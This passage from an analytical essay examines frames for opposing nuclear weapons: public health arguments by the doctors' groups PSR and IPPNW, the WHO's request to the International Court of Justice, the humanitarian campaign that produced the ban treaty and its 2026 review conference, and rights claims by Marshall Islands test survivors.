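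Some advocates now rely less on climate effects. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, argues in *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* that even a "limited" exchange could cause failures in food, water, power and finance far from the explosions. This argument holds even if the soot estimates are too high. But it still depends on scale, so a planner who accepts it can propose using ten small weapons on remote military bases instead of a hundred on cities. To object to the smaller strike, a campaigner has to talk about the people living near the bases and who would treat them.

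## Public health: the doctors' campaign against nuclear war

The public health case against nuclear weapons starts with the injured, so one bomb on one city is enough to make it, even without a global famine. Boston doctors set out the argument in 1962. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), which American and Soviet doctors founded in 1980, took it to both superpowers and won the Nobel Peace Prize. In the 1990s campaigners tried to get a ruling against the weapons through the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, but the International Court of Justice refused to answer the WHO's question.

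### The argument from Boston

Bernard Lown, a Boston cardiologist, was working on the defibrillator when he heard the British peace campaigner Philip Noel-Baker speak about nuclear war. Lown began inviting colleagues to his house to study the subject, and in 1961 they founded Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR). *Chain Reactions* (Miller, 2018) describes the papers that the group published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 31 May 1962. The group assumed a 20-megaton bomb on Boston and an 8-megaton bomb on a nearby air base, a simplified version of an attack that a congressional subcommittee considered likely. In this scenario, about two million of the region's roughly 3.5 million people would die at once, and another million would need medical care. The Boston bomb would flatten everything within four miles, including most of the hospitals.

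The argument from these figures has three steps. First, no health system could treat the casualties. At a Harvard symposium in 1980, the public health dean Howard Hiatt estimated that a 20-megaton explosion in Boston would leave each doctor with about 17,000 survivors needing care, according to The Harvard Crimson's *We'll All Go Together*. A doctor who worked twenty hours a day and gave each patient ten minutes would take almost five months to see them all once. Most patients would have no morphine, intravenous fluids, antibiotics or dressings, as IPPNW's *1981 Airlie House Congress Declaration* notes.

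Second, doctors should prevent what they cannot treat. Rabies is almost always fatal once symptoms appear, so doctors vaccinate people beforehand. Third, prevention is part of a doctor's job, so preventing nuclear war is too. Lown and his colleagues Victor Sidel and Jack Geiger called it "a new area of preventive medicine".

The claim about treatment is well supported, although the numbers depend on the bomb's explosive power. The radius of blast damage grows with roughly the cube root of that power, so a 300-kiloton warhead, closer to the size of most modern ones, would flatten everything within about one mile instead of four. More hospitals would survive, but they would still be overwhelmed, since the United States has only about 2,000 beds in specialist burn units.

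The medical argument shows why preventing nuclear war matters, but it is much weaker as a guide to which policy would prevent it. Defence officials also want to prevent nuclear war, and most believe deterrence does so. Doctors can compare people who received rabies vaccine with people who did not, but nobody can compare deterrence with disarmament that way.

### A partner in Moscow

Abraham recalls in *Physicians for Social Responsibility* that PSR went dormant during the Vietnam War and revived from 1978, with the Australian paediatrician Helen Caldicott among its leaders. Lown thought the group had influenced public opinion but had not slowed the arms race. In a 1994 interview (Spencer, *Lown, Bernard*), he said that opponents answered every argument with "You can't trust the Russians." More casualty figures could not overcome that objection, so Lown looked for Soviet doctors who would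 make the case alongside Americans.

Lown approached Yevgeny Chazov, a fellow cardiologist he had known for twenty years and the personal doctor of the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev. Lown's memoir, *Prescription for Survival*, explains that the movement needed somebody with enough political standing to speak without fear of being sent to a labour camp. Chazov at first refused because he expected politicians to take over the movement and ruin both men's careers, but he agreed in March 1980. Within five years IPPNW had 145,000 members in affiliated groups across forty countries.

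In June 1982 three American and three Soviet doctors discussed nuclear war for an hour on Soviet national television. Lown cited an estimate of 100 to 150 million viewers. The doctors told them that the Soviet armed forces could not protect them and that people in shelters would burn or suffocate. The broadcast was striking because some Soviet officials were still implying that their country could survive a nuclear war. Time's *Physicians' Plea* noted the same contrast between such official claims and Chazov's public remarks. Lown's colleagues offered the recording to the three main American networks, but none wanted it.

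Chazov's position also made IPPNW easy to criticise. In 1973 he had signed a letter attacking the physicist Andrei Sakharov, the best-known Soviet dissident, and the letter resurfaced when IPPNW won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Nobel peace Prize Won by Anti-War Physicians* that the Soviet government welcomed the award, although it had denounced Sakharov's prize ten years earlier. The editor of *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, recalls in *Geopolitical Issues and Responsibilities of Medical and Scientific Journals* that critics called the organisation a vehicle for Soviet propaganda.

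Lown rejected the charge, but his account supports part of it. Soviet leaders expected to approve what Chazov said abroad, and a representative of the party's Central Committee travelled with him. A more independent Soviet doctor would have been easier to defend in the West, but would not have had access to Brezhnev or been given an hour of television.

### Reagan and missile defence

The doctors reached Ronald Reagan, but there is little sign that they persuaded him. He met Caldicott on 6 December 1982 because he had promised his daughter Patti that he would. In that day's *Diary Entry*, Reagan (1982) described Caldicott as "a nice, caring person" who "knows an awful lot of things that aren't true". The White House refused to send IPPNW a message in 1981 and 1982, but in 1983 it sent one declaring that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Reagan had already said the same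 thing in April 1982, when he was still turning IPPNW down, but Lown took the message as a change of policy forced by public pressure.

Pressure from the wider peace movement is a more plausible influence. In the spring of 1982, millions of Americans supported a "freeze" on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons by both superpowers. Reagan's aides urged him to address a popular issue that threatened his military build-up, according to Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control*. The doctors were only one part of the movement. That April James Muller, one of IPPNW's American founders, complained in his journal that *Newsweek*'s guide to the movement had left the doctors out, according to Abrams (1994), *Origins of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War*.

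Reagan (1983) offered the public a different remedy on 23 March 1983, in the speech now known as *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*. He described his subject as "peace and national security" and promised "a new hope for our children". He wanted scientists to develop a system that could destroy missiles in flight, and asked whether it would not be better to save lives than to avenge them. He also argued that a freeze would make the country less secure.

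Reagan's missile defence plan was an effective counter-frame because it accepted much of what the doctors had said. Reagan agreed that people were defenceless and should not have to rely for ever on the threat of retaliation. But his plan put engineers and the defence department in charge, and frightened parents could support it without asking the government to give up any warheads.

To answer the medical argument, such a shield would also have to be nearly perfect. If an enemy launched 5,000 warheads and the system stopped 95 percent of them, 250 would still arrive, and one is enough to overwhelm a city's hospitals. The programme never produced the shield Reagan described, but it did affect policy. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed eliminating their nuclear weapons, and the talks failed largely because Reagan would not confine missile-defence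 research to the laboratory. Reagan had been interested in missile defence before he became president, so public fear was not his only motive for the programme.

### Gorbachev and the test moratorium

The evidence that the doctors influenced Gorbachev is stronger, although most of it comes from people who were involved. From 1983 Lown argued that one superpower should take a first step without waiting for a treaty and challenge the other to match it. IPPNW's *1984 Espoo Congress declaration* proposed ending all nuclear testing as the initial "prescription". Chazov resisted having the Soviet Union go first until January 1985, when Lown talked him into signing a statement minutes before a press conference in Los Angeles, apparently without Moscow's permission.

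In May, two months after Gorbachev took power, officials at a banquet in Moscow told Lown that he had succeeded and that an announcement would come in July. On 29 July, Gorbachev announced that Soviet nuclear tests would stop on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima.

If Lown remembered this correctly, Soviet officials linked the decision to his campaign before it was announced, which is better evidence of his influence than praise given afterwards. But he was speaking nine years later and acknowledged that most of the Soviet scientists he spoke to already supported the idea. The moratorium also failed to achieve its purpose. A senior Soviet diplomat had warned Lown that the United States would ignore it and that Moscow would then have to resume testing. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

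IPPNW's supporters also credit it with a part in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles. In 1993 Gorbachev sent Lown a note. As Lown recalled it, Gorbachev wrote that the treaty would probably not have happened without Lown's help. In the version that Scarry (2015) reproduces on a blog, Gorbachev also credits "other effective antinuclear initiatives". When Spencer asked why Gorbachev had accepted the treaty, Lown said he knew of no foreign influence on the decision. He thought that Pugwash, a series of conferences for scientists, had more influence by then.

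Other accounts point to causes outside medicine. The physicist Frank von Hippel, whom Lown introduced to a future Gorbachev adviser, believes the freeze movement mattered because it showed Soviet leaders that the American military had opponents at home (*Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control*, von Hippel, 2021). Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, quotes Gorbachev as saying that reformers in the Soviet leadership already knew the figures and the scientists' conclusions, but were shocked when they had to sign nuclear documents themselves. Evidently, medical information had not been enough to make them feel responsible. IPPNW probably helped to bring about the test moratorium, but its effect on the missile treaty is much harder to establish.

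### The World Health Organization goes to court

WHO published two reports, in 1983 and 1987, on what a nuclear war would do to health and health services. Like the Boston doctors, its experts concluded that prevention was the only possible treatment. In the 1987 report they added that it was not for them to outline the political steps toward prevention.

Campaigners then tried to get a health body to take such a step. IPPNW's *30 Years Later* (2026) recounts that the doctors pursued a request through WHO while an association of lawyers pursued a similar one at the UN General Assembly. In May 1993 the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, asked the International Court of Justice whether, given the health and environmental effects, a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, including WHO's constitution. The Assembly reasoned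 that preventing the harm required clarity about the law.

On 8 July 1996 the International Court of Justice decided by eleven votes to three that it could not answer WHO's question about the legality of using nuclear weapons. *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) sets out three conditions for a request from a UN agency. The General Assembly must have authorised the agency to ask for opinions, the question must be a legal one, and it must arise within the scope of the agency's activities. The judges found that WHO met the first two conditions, and that the question was still a legal one despite its political side. They found that it did not meet the third.

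The judges rejected WHO's request because they found that the legality of using nuclear weapons fell outside the scope of its activities. They accepted that WHO could study the weapons' effects and take measures to protect people's health if somebody used them. But they reasoned that an attack would have the same effects on health whether or not it was lawful, so WHO could do this work without knowing whether the weapons were legal.

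The Court supported this with the "principle of speciality". Unlike a state, which has general powers, an international organisation has only the powers that states give it for a particular purpose and any others it needs to carry out that purpose. States had given questions of armaments and the use of force to the United Nations itself. If an agency could rule on any weapon that affected its work, the UN's cultural agency could do the same for bombs that damage monuments. The judges also cited the experts' 1987 disclaimer about political steps, which had protected WHO's neutrality but now counted against its request.

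Judges Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma dissented. One can reasonably object to the majority's view of prevention, because health bodies often ask for laws against the causes of disease, and WHO later negotiated a treaty on tobacco. But recommending a new law is different from asking a court whether existing law already forbids an act of war. The ruling left WHO free to describe the harm in full detail, but WHO could not use that evidence to open a case about the weapons. The Court answered the General Assembly's separate question on the same day.

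### The 2025 vote for a new study

WHO last reported on the health effects of nuclear war in 1993, and its mandate to work on the subject lapsed in 2020, according to IPPNW's *We need to end nuclear weapons before they end us* (2025). Twelve states, including Kazakhstan and the Marshall Islands, where the Soviet Union and the United States had tested weapons, asked the World Health Assembly to renew the mandate. An early draft of the resolution, WHO's *Effects of [nuclear weapons and] nuclear war on health and [health] services* (2025), has brackets around disputed wording. The final title, WHO's *Effects of nuclear war on public health* (2025), no longer mentions the weapons. The resolution asks WHO's director-general to update the three old reports, cooperate with other bodies and report on progress in 2029, but it does not address legality.

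The Assembly adopted it on 26 May 2025 with 14 votes against and 28 abstentions. Russia, North Korea, Britain, France and ten other European states voted against. IPPNW's *Effects of nuclear war on public health* (2025) gives 86 votes in favour, while *WHO Mandated to Update of 30-Year-Old Review on Health Impacts* (Fletcher, 2025) gives 84.

Britain, speaking for about 16 European countries, objected that everyone already knew how devastating a nuclear war would be. It had made the same objection to the scientific panel that the UN General Assembly had approved five months earlier. Britain also said that WHO was short of money and would duplicate the panel's work, although the General Assembly had asked WHO to contribute studies to the panel. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that a constant reminder would be useful and that the organisation could save money by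 working with other UN bodies.

The concern about duplication is fair coming from Germany, which had voted for the panel, but less convincing from Britain and France, which had voted against it. India abstained. The Permanent Mission of India (2025) said that the subject belonged in disarmament bodies, although India had also abstained when the panel came before the General Assembly's disarmament committee.

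Moving the issue to a health forum did not make it less divisive. Nine NATO members had voted for the UN panel, but none voted for the WHO study, according to an IPPNW official whom Fletcher quotes. The budget may explain some of the difference. Even so, the vote is poor evidence that governments will relax their positions on nuclear weapons when the subject is health.

### Do doctors exceed their competence?

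Caldicott recalled that journalists early on asked why doctors were talking about a political issue (Drollette, 2018). The conservative magazine Chronicles made the same complaint about the 1985 Nobel prize, arguing that respect earned in one field does not readily carry over to another. The doctors' best reply comes from the historian Paula Michaels, who says in Miller's article that asking whether shelters would save people is a political act, and so is choosing not to ask. If doctors kept quiet about injuries they would have to treat, the public would have to rely for information on the governments that own the weapons.

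That answers the charge as far as injuries are concerned, but the doctors also recommend military policies. *Reducing the risks of nuclear war*, an editorial that medical journals published jointly in 2023, called on nuclear-armed states to promise not to use the weapons first and to take them off high alert. These may be good policies, but doctors have no special knowledge of whether they would make war less likely. The doctors can fairly respond that defence planners' theories are also untested in a nuclear war.

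Some doctors also dispute the campaign's medical advice. Physicians for Civil Defense, an American group, attacked PSR in *Activist Doctors Still Disseminating Flawed, Dangerous Advice on Nuclear Weapons* (2015). The group wrongly treats nuclear winter as discredited, but the case for civil defence has some merit. People outside the area of blast and fire can greatly reduce their exposure to fallout by staying indoors for the first day or two. A campaign that says medicine can do almost nothing may discourage them from learning this. Lown objected that shelters would fail in a full-scale war and could make leaders more willing to start one.

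IPPNW made its case again on 3 December 2026, at the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Kati Juva, a Finnish neurologist and the organisation's co-president, told delegates that when there is no cure, the only option is prevention. She noted that the Hiroshima bomb destroyed 42 of the city's 45 hospitals. She also asked governments to support the UN and WHO studies and to keep health experts among the treaty's scientific advisers (IPPNW, 2026).

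Juva also said that nuclear tests had caused around one million excess cancer deaths. The American Public Health Association also supports abolition, but its *Toward a World Free of Nuclear Weapons* (2020) cites an estimate of tens of thousands of fatal cancers by 2000. Longer time spans and different assumptions about low doses could account for much of the gap, but speakers whose influence depends on medical accuracy would do better to give the range of estimates.

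The delegates needed little persuading, since IPPNW had launched the campaign that led to the treaty, and the governments that joined it had already renounced nuclear weapons.

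## Humanitarian harm: the treaty banning nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), or ban treaty, came out of the most deliberate attempt so far to change how governments talk about nuclear weapons. From about 2010, a group of diplomats, campaigners and Red Cross officials focused on what any use of a nuclear weapon would do to people, rather than on how many warheads each power needs. In July 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty that forbids its members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, nor has any NATO member.

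### The landmine model

Governments have usually negotiated about weapons to protect themselves from one another, often under a consensus rule that lets any major power block the result. Docherty, a Harvard lawyer who took part in the negotiations on cluster munitions and on the nuclear ban, contrasts this with "humanitarian disarmament", which aims to end human suffering. The first big test of this approach was anti-personnel mines, which maim farmers and children for decades after a war. Talks within an existing UN weapons convention had produced only restrictions on mines. In October 1996 Canada invited governments that wanted a complete ban to negotiate one separately, and they adopted the Mine Ban Treaty in September 1997. Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs that often fail to explode until someone disturbs them. That treaty followed in May 2008,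 fifteen months after the first meeting in Oslo.

Both processes went ahead without the largest military powers. Campaigners relied on stigma, a shared judgement that a decent government does not own such a weapon, and hoped that even states outside the treaty would feel obliged to justify their position. Research by the political scientist Adam Bower, reported in *Contests of legitimacy and value* (Considine, 2019), suggests that this happened with mines. Bower found that powerful states outside the mine treaty had changed both what they did with mines and how they justified it.

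The war in Ukraine has since shown the limits of that stigma. Russia has laid mines on a huge scale, and the United States agreed in November 2024 to supply them to Ukraine. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the mine ban treaty in the winter of 2025–26 because they feared a Russian attack. Governments set the stigma aside when they thought they needed mines, and nuclear-armed states say they always need their nuclear weapons.

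### From one phrase to a treaty

Ritchie and Egeland (2018), in *The Diplomacy of Resistance*, trace the nuclear campaign to informal lunches in 2009 and 2010 among people who had worked together on cluster munitions. Some of them had come to think that disarmament would make no progress while governments treated nuclear weapons as legitimate, or even prestigious. They began with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states and commits them to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Every other member promises not to acquire the weapons. Many of these other members thought the five had not kept their commitment.

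In April 2010 the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Jakob Kellenberger, gave a speech on ending the era of nuclear weapons. At the NPT review conference the next month, Austria, Mexico, Norway and Switzerland got a phrase about the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of "any use" of nuclear weapons into the final document. All five nuclear-weapon states accepted it, even though "any use" makes no exception for a small strike or a justified one. Ritchie and Egeland think the wording gave diplomats political cover for bolder proposals. Sixteen states supported a first joint statement on the humanitarian consequences in 2012, and by 2015 nearly 160 supported a later version.

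The evidence came from three conferences. In Oslo in March 2013, governments heard doctors, aid agencies and scientists describe what would follow a nuclear explosion. In Nayarit, Mexico, in February 2014, they also heard research on near misses. In Vienna that December, Austria argued that nobody could deal adequately with the casualties of even one explosion in a populated area, and pledged to work to "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate" the weapons. Eventually, 127 states endorsed the pledge. The five nuclear-weapon states boycotted the first two conferences, but the United States and Britain attended the one in Vienna.

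Besides hosting the first conference, Norway paid for several years of research at sympathetic institutes and helped the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which IPPNW had launched in 2007, to set up an office in Geneva. Many established American groups depended on funders who preferred cautious steps, so the organisers wanted a more radical partner. The organisers typically excluded groups that doubted the case for a ban, according to Ritchie and Egeland, so campaigners looked more united than they were.

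ICAN also changed its demand from a comprehensive convention for dismantling every arsenal, which nobody could negotiate without the nuclear-armed states, to a simple ban, which needed only the states that were willing to sign. Kmentt (2021), in *The Humanitarian Initiative and the TPNW*, explains that a ban was the one concrete step that states without nuclear weapons could take by themselves. Kmentt, an Austrian diplomat, helped create the campaign and the treaty.

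The 2015 NPT review conference ended without agreement, and a UN working group took up the ban the following year. A group of 21 states, including American allies, proposed smaller "building blocks" that would fit the existing forums, but the majority preferred a ban. In December 2016 the General Assembly voted by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to open negotiations. The United States had argued publicly that a ban would be useless or harmful. But it privately told its NATO allies to vote against negotiations because a ban could delegitimise deterrence, so American officials evidently took the threat of stigma seriously.

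On 7 July 2017 the negotiators adopted the treaty by 122 votes to one, with Singapore abstaining. The Netherlands, the only NATO member that took part, voted against. Norway had paid for much of the campaign, but its government changed in late 2013, and it put its NATO alliance first and did not attend. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize that autumn, and the treaty came into force on 22 January 2021.

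### Who could now speak

Under the security frame, a country without nuclear weapons has little standing in a discussion about them, because it has no arsenal to cut and may not be anyone's target. If the subject is fallout, famine and overwhelmed hospitals, its government has citizens to protect like any other. Espen Barth Eide, Norway's foreign minister, made this point when he closed the Oslo conference by calling nuclear disarmament "everybody's concern". Kmentt calls this a democratic shift, because it opened the issue to more states and to people outside the small circle of security experts.

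The new frame also shifted the burden of justification to nuclear-armed governments. Considine quotes John Borrie, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, on the "dissonance between the claims of states and their actual behaviour". Nuclear-armed governments say they respect the laws of war, which require armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid disproportionate harm. Kmentt asks how their planners apply those rules to a military target in a large city, or to people in a neutral country downwind.

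Ritchie and Egeland find that the campaign changed how diplomats from smaller states saw themselves. Shorna-Kay Richards of Jamaica said in a 2016 lecture that the humanitarian approach had proved that such states "have agency." South Africa compared the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states to apartheid. More states attended the humanitarian conferences in 2013 and 2014 than the NPT meetings in those years.

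The forum mattered at least as much as the rhetoric. NPT conferences work by consensus, so one government can block a final document. In the General Assembly, a majority can start negotiations and each state has one vote, so Jamaica counted for as much as the United States. The change of forum allowed the majority to write a treaty, but the nuclear-armed states were free to ignore it because a treaty binds only the states that join.

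### Why stigma works differently on nuclear weapons

Considine, who observed the final negotiations in New York, doubts that the method used to ban landmines can easily be applied to nuclear weapons. States that kept their mines generally did not defend them as legitimate or attack the process that banned them. But after the vote on the nuclear ban, the United States, Britain and France said that they would never join and that the ban threatened the arrangements that keep the peace.

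An army also benefits from mines by laying them, so a taboo on their use removes most of the reason to own them, but a government benefits from nuclear weapons mainly by threatening to use them. That threat is more frightening the worse the result would be. The nuclear-weapon states could therefore agree in 2010 that any use would be catastrophic and still regard their arsenals as necessary.

Campaigners want governments to see the bomb as one more inhumane weapon, with no special prestige. Yet, as Considine observes, they often make their case by stressing that its violence is unique.

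The five nuclear-weapon states treat the NPT as legal recognition of their arsenals, a reading that other members dispute. Supporters of the ban praised the NPT in the new treaty's preamble as the "cornerstone" of disarmament and non-proliferation, rather than attacking this arrangement directly. They then argued over eight words in Article 18 of the ban treaty, which protects members' duties under other agreements "where those obligations are consistent with the Treaty". Sweden, Switzerland and several others wanted to delete the phrase because it might place the ban above the NPT. Austria, Brazil and South Africa insisted on keeping it, while maintaining that the two treaties complement each other.

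Negotiators also disagreed about withdrawal from the treaty. Under Article 17, a member may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its "supreme interests". Chile, Ghana, South Africa and others wanted to remove this clause, and Palestine pointed out that nuclear-armed states justify their arsenals in similar language. Egypt, Iran and Sweden defended the clause as a sovereign right, and it stayed. A government can therefore condemn nuclear weapons under all circumstances and still reserve the right to withdraw if its survival is at stake. Considine treats the compromise as normal, since most treaties contain some, but it shows that even the ban's supporters had not fully given up the idea that national survival comes first.

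Considine concludes that supporters will have to challenge the existing nuclear order harder than they have so far. They could criticise the NPT more openly or take less part in its meetings. A mass withdrawal, which another scholar has defended, seems extreme to Considine. The diagnosis is persuasive, but the remedy is risky because the NPT contains the five states' legal commitment to negotiate disarmament and discourages new countries from building the bomb. Supporters who weakened it could lose their best legal argument and see neighbouring countries acquire nuclear weapons. It is also not obvious why a government that ignored the ban would respond to lower attendance at NPT meetings.

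### Deterrence and the supporters' replies

Opponents of the ban often say that it cannot eliminate a single warhead unless the states that own them take part. Kmentt calls this circular, because the treaty doesn't bind those states only because they refuse to join. Kmentt adds that bans on biological and chemical weapons also created a legal basis for eliminating them. The chemical case is a poor parallel, though, because the owners had already largely decided to give the weapons up before the ban. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their chemical weapons, and helped write the global ban that followed.

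The claim that the ban undermines the NPT has less support. The last three NPT review conferences failed, but for other reasons. In 2015, before the ban existed, governments disagreed over a proposed Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia rejected wording about a Ukrainian nuclear power station it had occupied. *Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review* (Asagiri, 2026) attributes the May 2026 failure partly to differences between the United States and Iran. Kmentt also notes that the ban's leading supporters have unusually good records under the NPT. South Africa dismantled its own nuclear weapons before joining the NPT.

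Critics also say that the treaty puts pressure on democracies but not on autocracies. Kmentt replies that open societies argue more about everything, including climate change and human rights, and that progress usually begins this way. That is true, but the critics would still have reason to complain if protest persuaded Britain to disarm and could not be organised in Russia. So far this is hypothetical, since no nuclear-armed democracy has changed its policy because of the treaty.

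Deterrence remains the central disagreement. Kmentt asks governments to weigh their belief that nuclear weapons prevent large wars against the knowledge that deterrence can fail. The humanitarian research helps with only part of this calculation. Suppose an official believes that the annual chance of a major war would be one in fifty without nuclear weapons, and that keeping them prevents such wars but creates a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of nuclear war. On those figures, the weapons are worth keeping unless a nuclear war would be more than twenty times as bad as the war they prevent. Better evidence about burns and famine could show that it would be, but not whether the official's probabilities are right, which is what much of the argument is about.

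Kmentt's more difficult challenge is that states without nuclear weapons bear some of the risk "against their will and outside their control", whether the cause is a deliberate attack, a misjudgement or an accident. A defender of deterrence can reply that those countries also benefit when great powers do not fight. But, as with fallout, nobody asked them whether they accepted the risk, and Kmentt says that nuclear-armed governments have never addressed the humanitarian findings in detail. To do so, they would have to admit that their policy accepts possible harm to bystanders for the sake of their own security.

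The same disagreement affects more modest proposals. Nuclear-armed states usually want to reduce risk by understanding each other better in a crisis, which would make deterrence safer. Supporters of the ban also want governments to take weapons off alert and out of service. Planners can see these steps as dangerous, because deterrence depends on visible readiness to use the weapons.

### Existential threats and human security

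The humanitarian campaign still used some of the language of security. Kmentt calls nuclear weapons "an existential threat to the survival of all humankind" and places the humanitarian evidence "firmly in a human security context". Kmentt insists that the fears of states without nuclear weapons are security concerns as valid as anyone else's.

Although the campaigners spoke of a threat to all humanity, they asked for quite ordinary measures: a conference, a vote and a treaty that parliaments could ratify. Hobson and Corry's worry about a global security elite therefore largely does not apply to them.

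Keeping the word "security" was useful because it allowed Austria to speak as a country defending its own interests, which other governments tend to take more seriously than charity. But the word also invites the usual reply about deterrence. Campaigners can avoid that reply by talking only about suffering, but then opponents can agree with them without changing anything, as they did in 2010.

### The first review conference

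Members of the ban treaty held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. By then 75 states had joined and another 26 had signed without ratifying, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Together these 101 states make up just over half the world's countries. At least 21 of the states that voted for the treaty in 2017 have neither signed nor joined it, including Sweden, which joined NATO in 2024.

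The delegates adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, Arete News reported in *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Agreement was easier than at the NPT conference in May because the main opponents are not members. The members attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and called nuclear weapons a threat "to the security of every state", as quoted in the Jiji Press report *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also promised dialogue with states outside the treaty.

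Some of those states will not even observe the treaty's meetings. Germany and Norway sent observers to the first two meetings of the treaty's members, in 2022 and 2023, but not to the third in 2025. Japan declined to observe the review conference. Its foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, said that attending "would send the wrong message" because the treaty conflicts with Japan's reliance on nuclear deterrence (Jiji Press, *Japan Not to Attend N-Arms Ban Treaty Review Conference*, 2026). The mayor of Hiroshima, Kazumi Matsui, responded that this was clearly contrary to the wishes of the survivors of the atomic bombings. The campaign aimed to make governments ashamed of relying on nuclear weapons, but Japan's ministers seem more worried about being associated with supporters of a ban.

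The nuclear-armed states have not reduced their reliance on the weapons either. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range arsenals expired in February 2026, and the world still has more than 12,000 warheads. Eleven days before the conference, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and repeated Reagan's statement that a nuclear war cannot be won. Asagiri reports, citing ICAN, that Xi also said nuclear weapons "must be completely banned and thoroughly destroyed". Xi had used similar words in 2017, but China has not signed the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

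In New York, the members also agreed to create an international mechanism to help people harmed by the use and testing of nuclear weapons, but they put off setting up a trust fund to pay for it.

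## Human rights: nuclear test survivors and the right to life

The human rights frame presents the harm from nuclear tests as a breach of duties that states owe to identifiable people. People who became ill after a test can then claim aid as a right, rather than request it from a government that is free to refuse. Survivors have won money and official recognition this way. The frame has done much less to limit nuclear weapons, partly because law designed for identifiable victims is hard to apply to a war that has not happened.

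### What a rights claim needs

A rights claim has four parts: a person who suffered harm, a state that owed that person a duty, an act or failure that broke the duty, and a remedy. A hypothetical example is a girl who was living on Rongelap, in the Marshall Islands, when fallout from the Castle Bravo test reached the atoll in March 1954, and who later had thyroid cancer. She is identifiable, and her medical record documents her illness. The United States exploded the bomb while governing the islands for the United Nations under an agreement that obliged it to "protect the health of the inhabitants". She could ask for treatment, compensation, an apology and the cleanup of her island.

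A future nuclear war lacks most of these parts. Nobody knows who the victims would be or which government would be at fault, and afterwards there might be no court to order a remedy. Courts do act to prevent some future harms, such as when they stop a deportation to a country where the person is likely to be tortured, but then both the person and the danger are specific.

In 1993 the Human Rights Committee, a group of experts who monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, rejected a complaint from more than 6,500 Dutch citizens that their government's preparations to host American cruise missiles violated their right to life. The Committee did not rule on the weapons, because the preparations had not made these people victims of an actual or imminent violation. In 1996 it rejected a complaint from two residents of French Polynesia about France's last underground tests,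 again because they had not shown a real threat to their own lives. People who became ill after a test might therefore have a better chance of succeeding than people who fear one.

### The Marshall Islands settlement

The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. In April 1954, weeks after the Bravo test, Marshallese leaders petitioned the UN to stop the testing, but it continued for four more years. American officials had evacuated Rongelap about two days after Bravo's fallout arrived. They let the islanders return in 1957, although the atoll was still contaminated, and doctors continued to study them. In 1985 the islanders left again on a Greenpeace ship because they feared for their children's health.

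Connecting one person's illness to one nuclear test is difficult. Researchers at the US National Cancer Institute estimated in 2010 that fallout would account for about 55 percent of cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and neighbouring Ailinginae in 1954. Among everyone who lived in the Marshall Islands during the testing years, the figure was about 1.6 percent. A tumour caused by radiation usually looks like any other, so a court that demanded individual proof would reject nearly every claim from the southern atolls, including the valid ones.

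The 1986 settlement avoided this problem. The United States accepted responsibility for compensation and provided a $150 million fund, and a Nuclear Claims Tribunal in the islands decided the claims. Anyone who had been in the country during the testing period and developed a listed illness could receive a fixed sum without proving its cause. The tribunal also valued the loss of land and the cost of cleaning it up. It awarded about $2.3 billion in total, about fifteen times the original fund, and many claimants died before receiving full payment.

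The settlement also closed the American courts to further claims. In 2000 the Marshall Islands asked Congress for more money, arguing that circumstances had changed, but Congress did not grant it, and in 2010 the Supreme Court declined to hear appeals from the people of Bikini and Enewetak. A new agreement in 2023 included a $700 million trust fund that can help affected communities, although the United States still regards the 1986 settlement as full and final. Rights claims usually end with a remedy, which appeals to the government paying for it partly because it closes the matter.

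### The 1996 opinion and General Comment 36

In July 1996, the International Court of Justice refused to answer a question from the World Health Organization. The same day, it answered one from the UN General Assembly, which had asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

The judges accepted that the right to life continues to apply in war. But the right forbids only "arbitrary" killing, and they held that the law of armed conflict determines which killings in war are arbitrary. They therefore assessed the use of nuclear weapons under that law rather than human rights law, and found that it would "generally" be unlawful. They could not say whether it would be lawful in extreme self-defence, when "the very survival of a State" was at stake.

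The judges divided seven to seven on that passage, and it was adopted only on the president's casting vote. The even split understates their agreement, because three of the seven opponents thought the weapons were always unlawful and objected to the exception. Ten of the fourteen judges therefore accepted that use would at least generally be illegal. But the exception covers the situation for which nuclear-armed governments say they keep the weapons, so the ruling did not reject the main argument of the security frame. The judges were also unanimous that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and conclude those negotiations.

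*General Comment 36*, the Human Rights Committee's October 2018 interpretation of the right to life, calls the threat or use of nuclear weapons "incompatible with respect for the right to life" and says it may be an international crime. It also says states should stop developing and testing the weapons, destroy their stockpiles, guard against accidental use and give adequate reparation to victims of testing.

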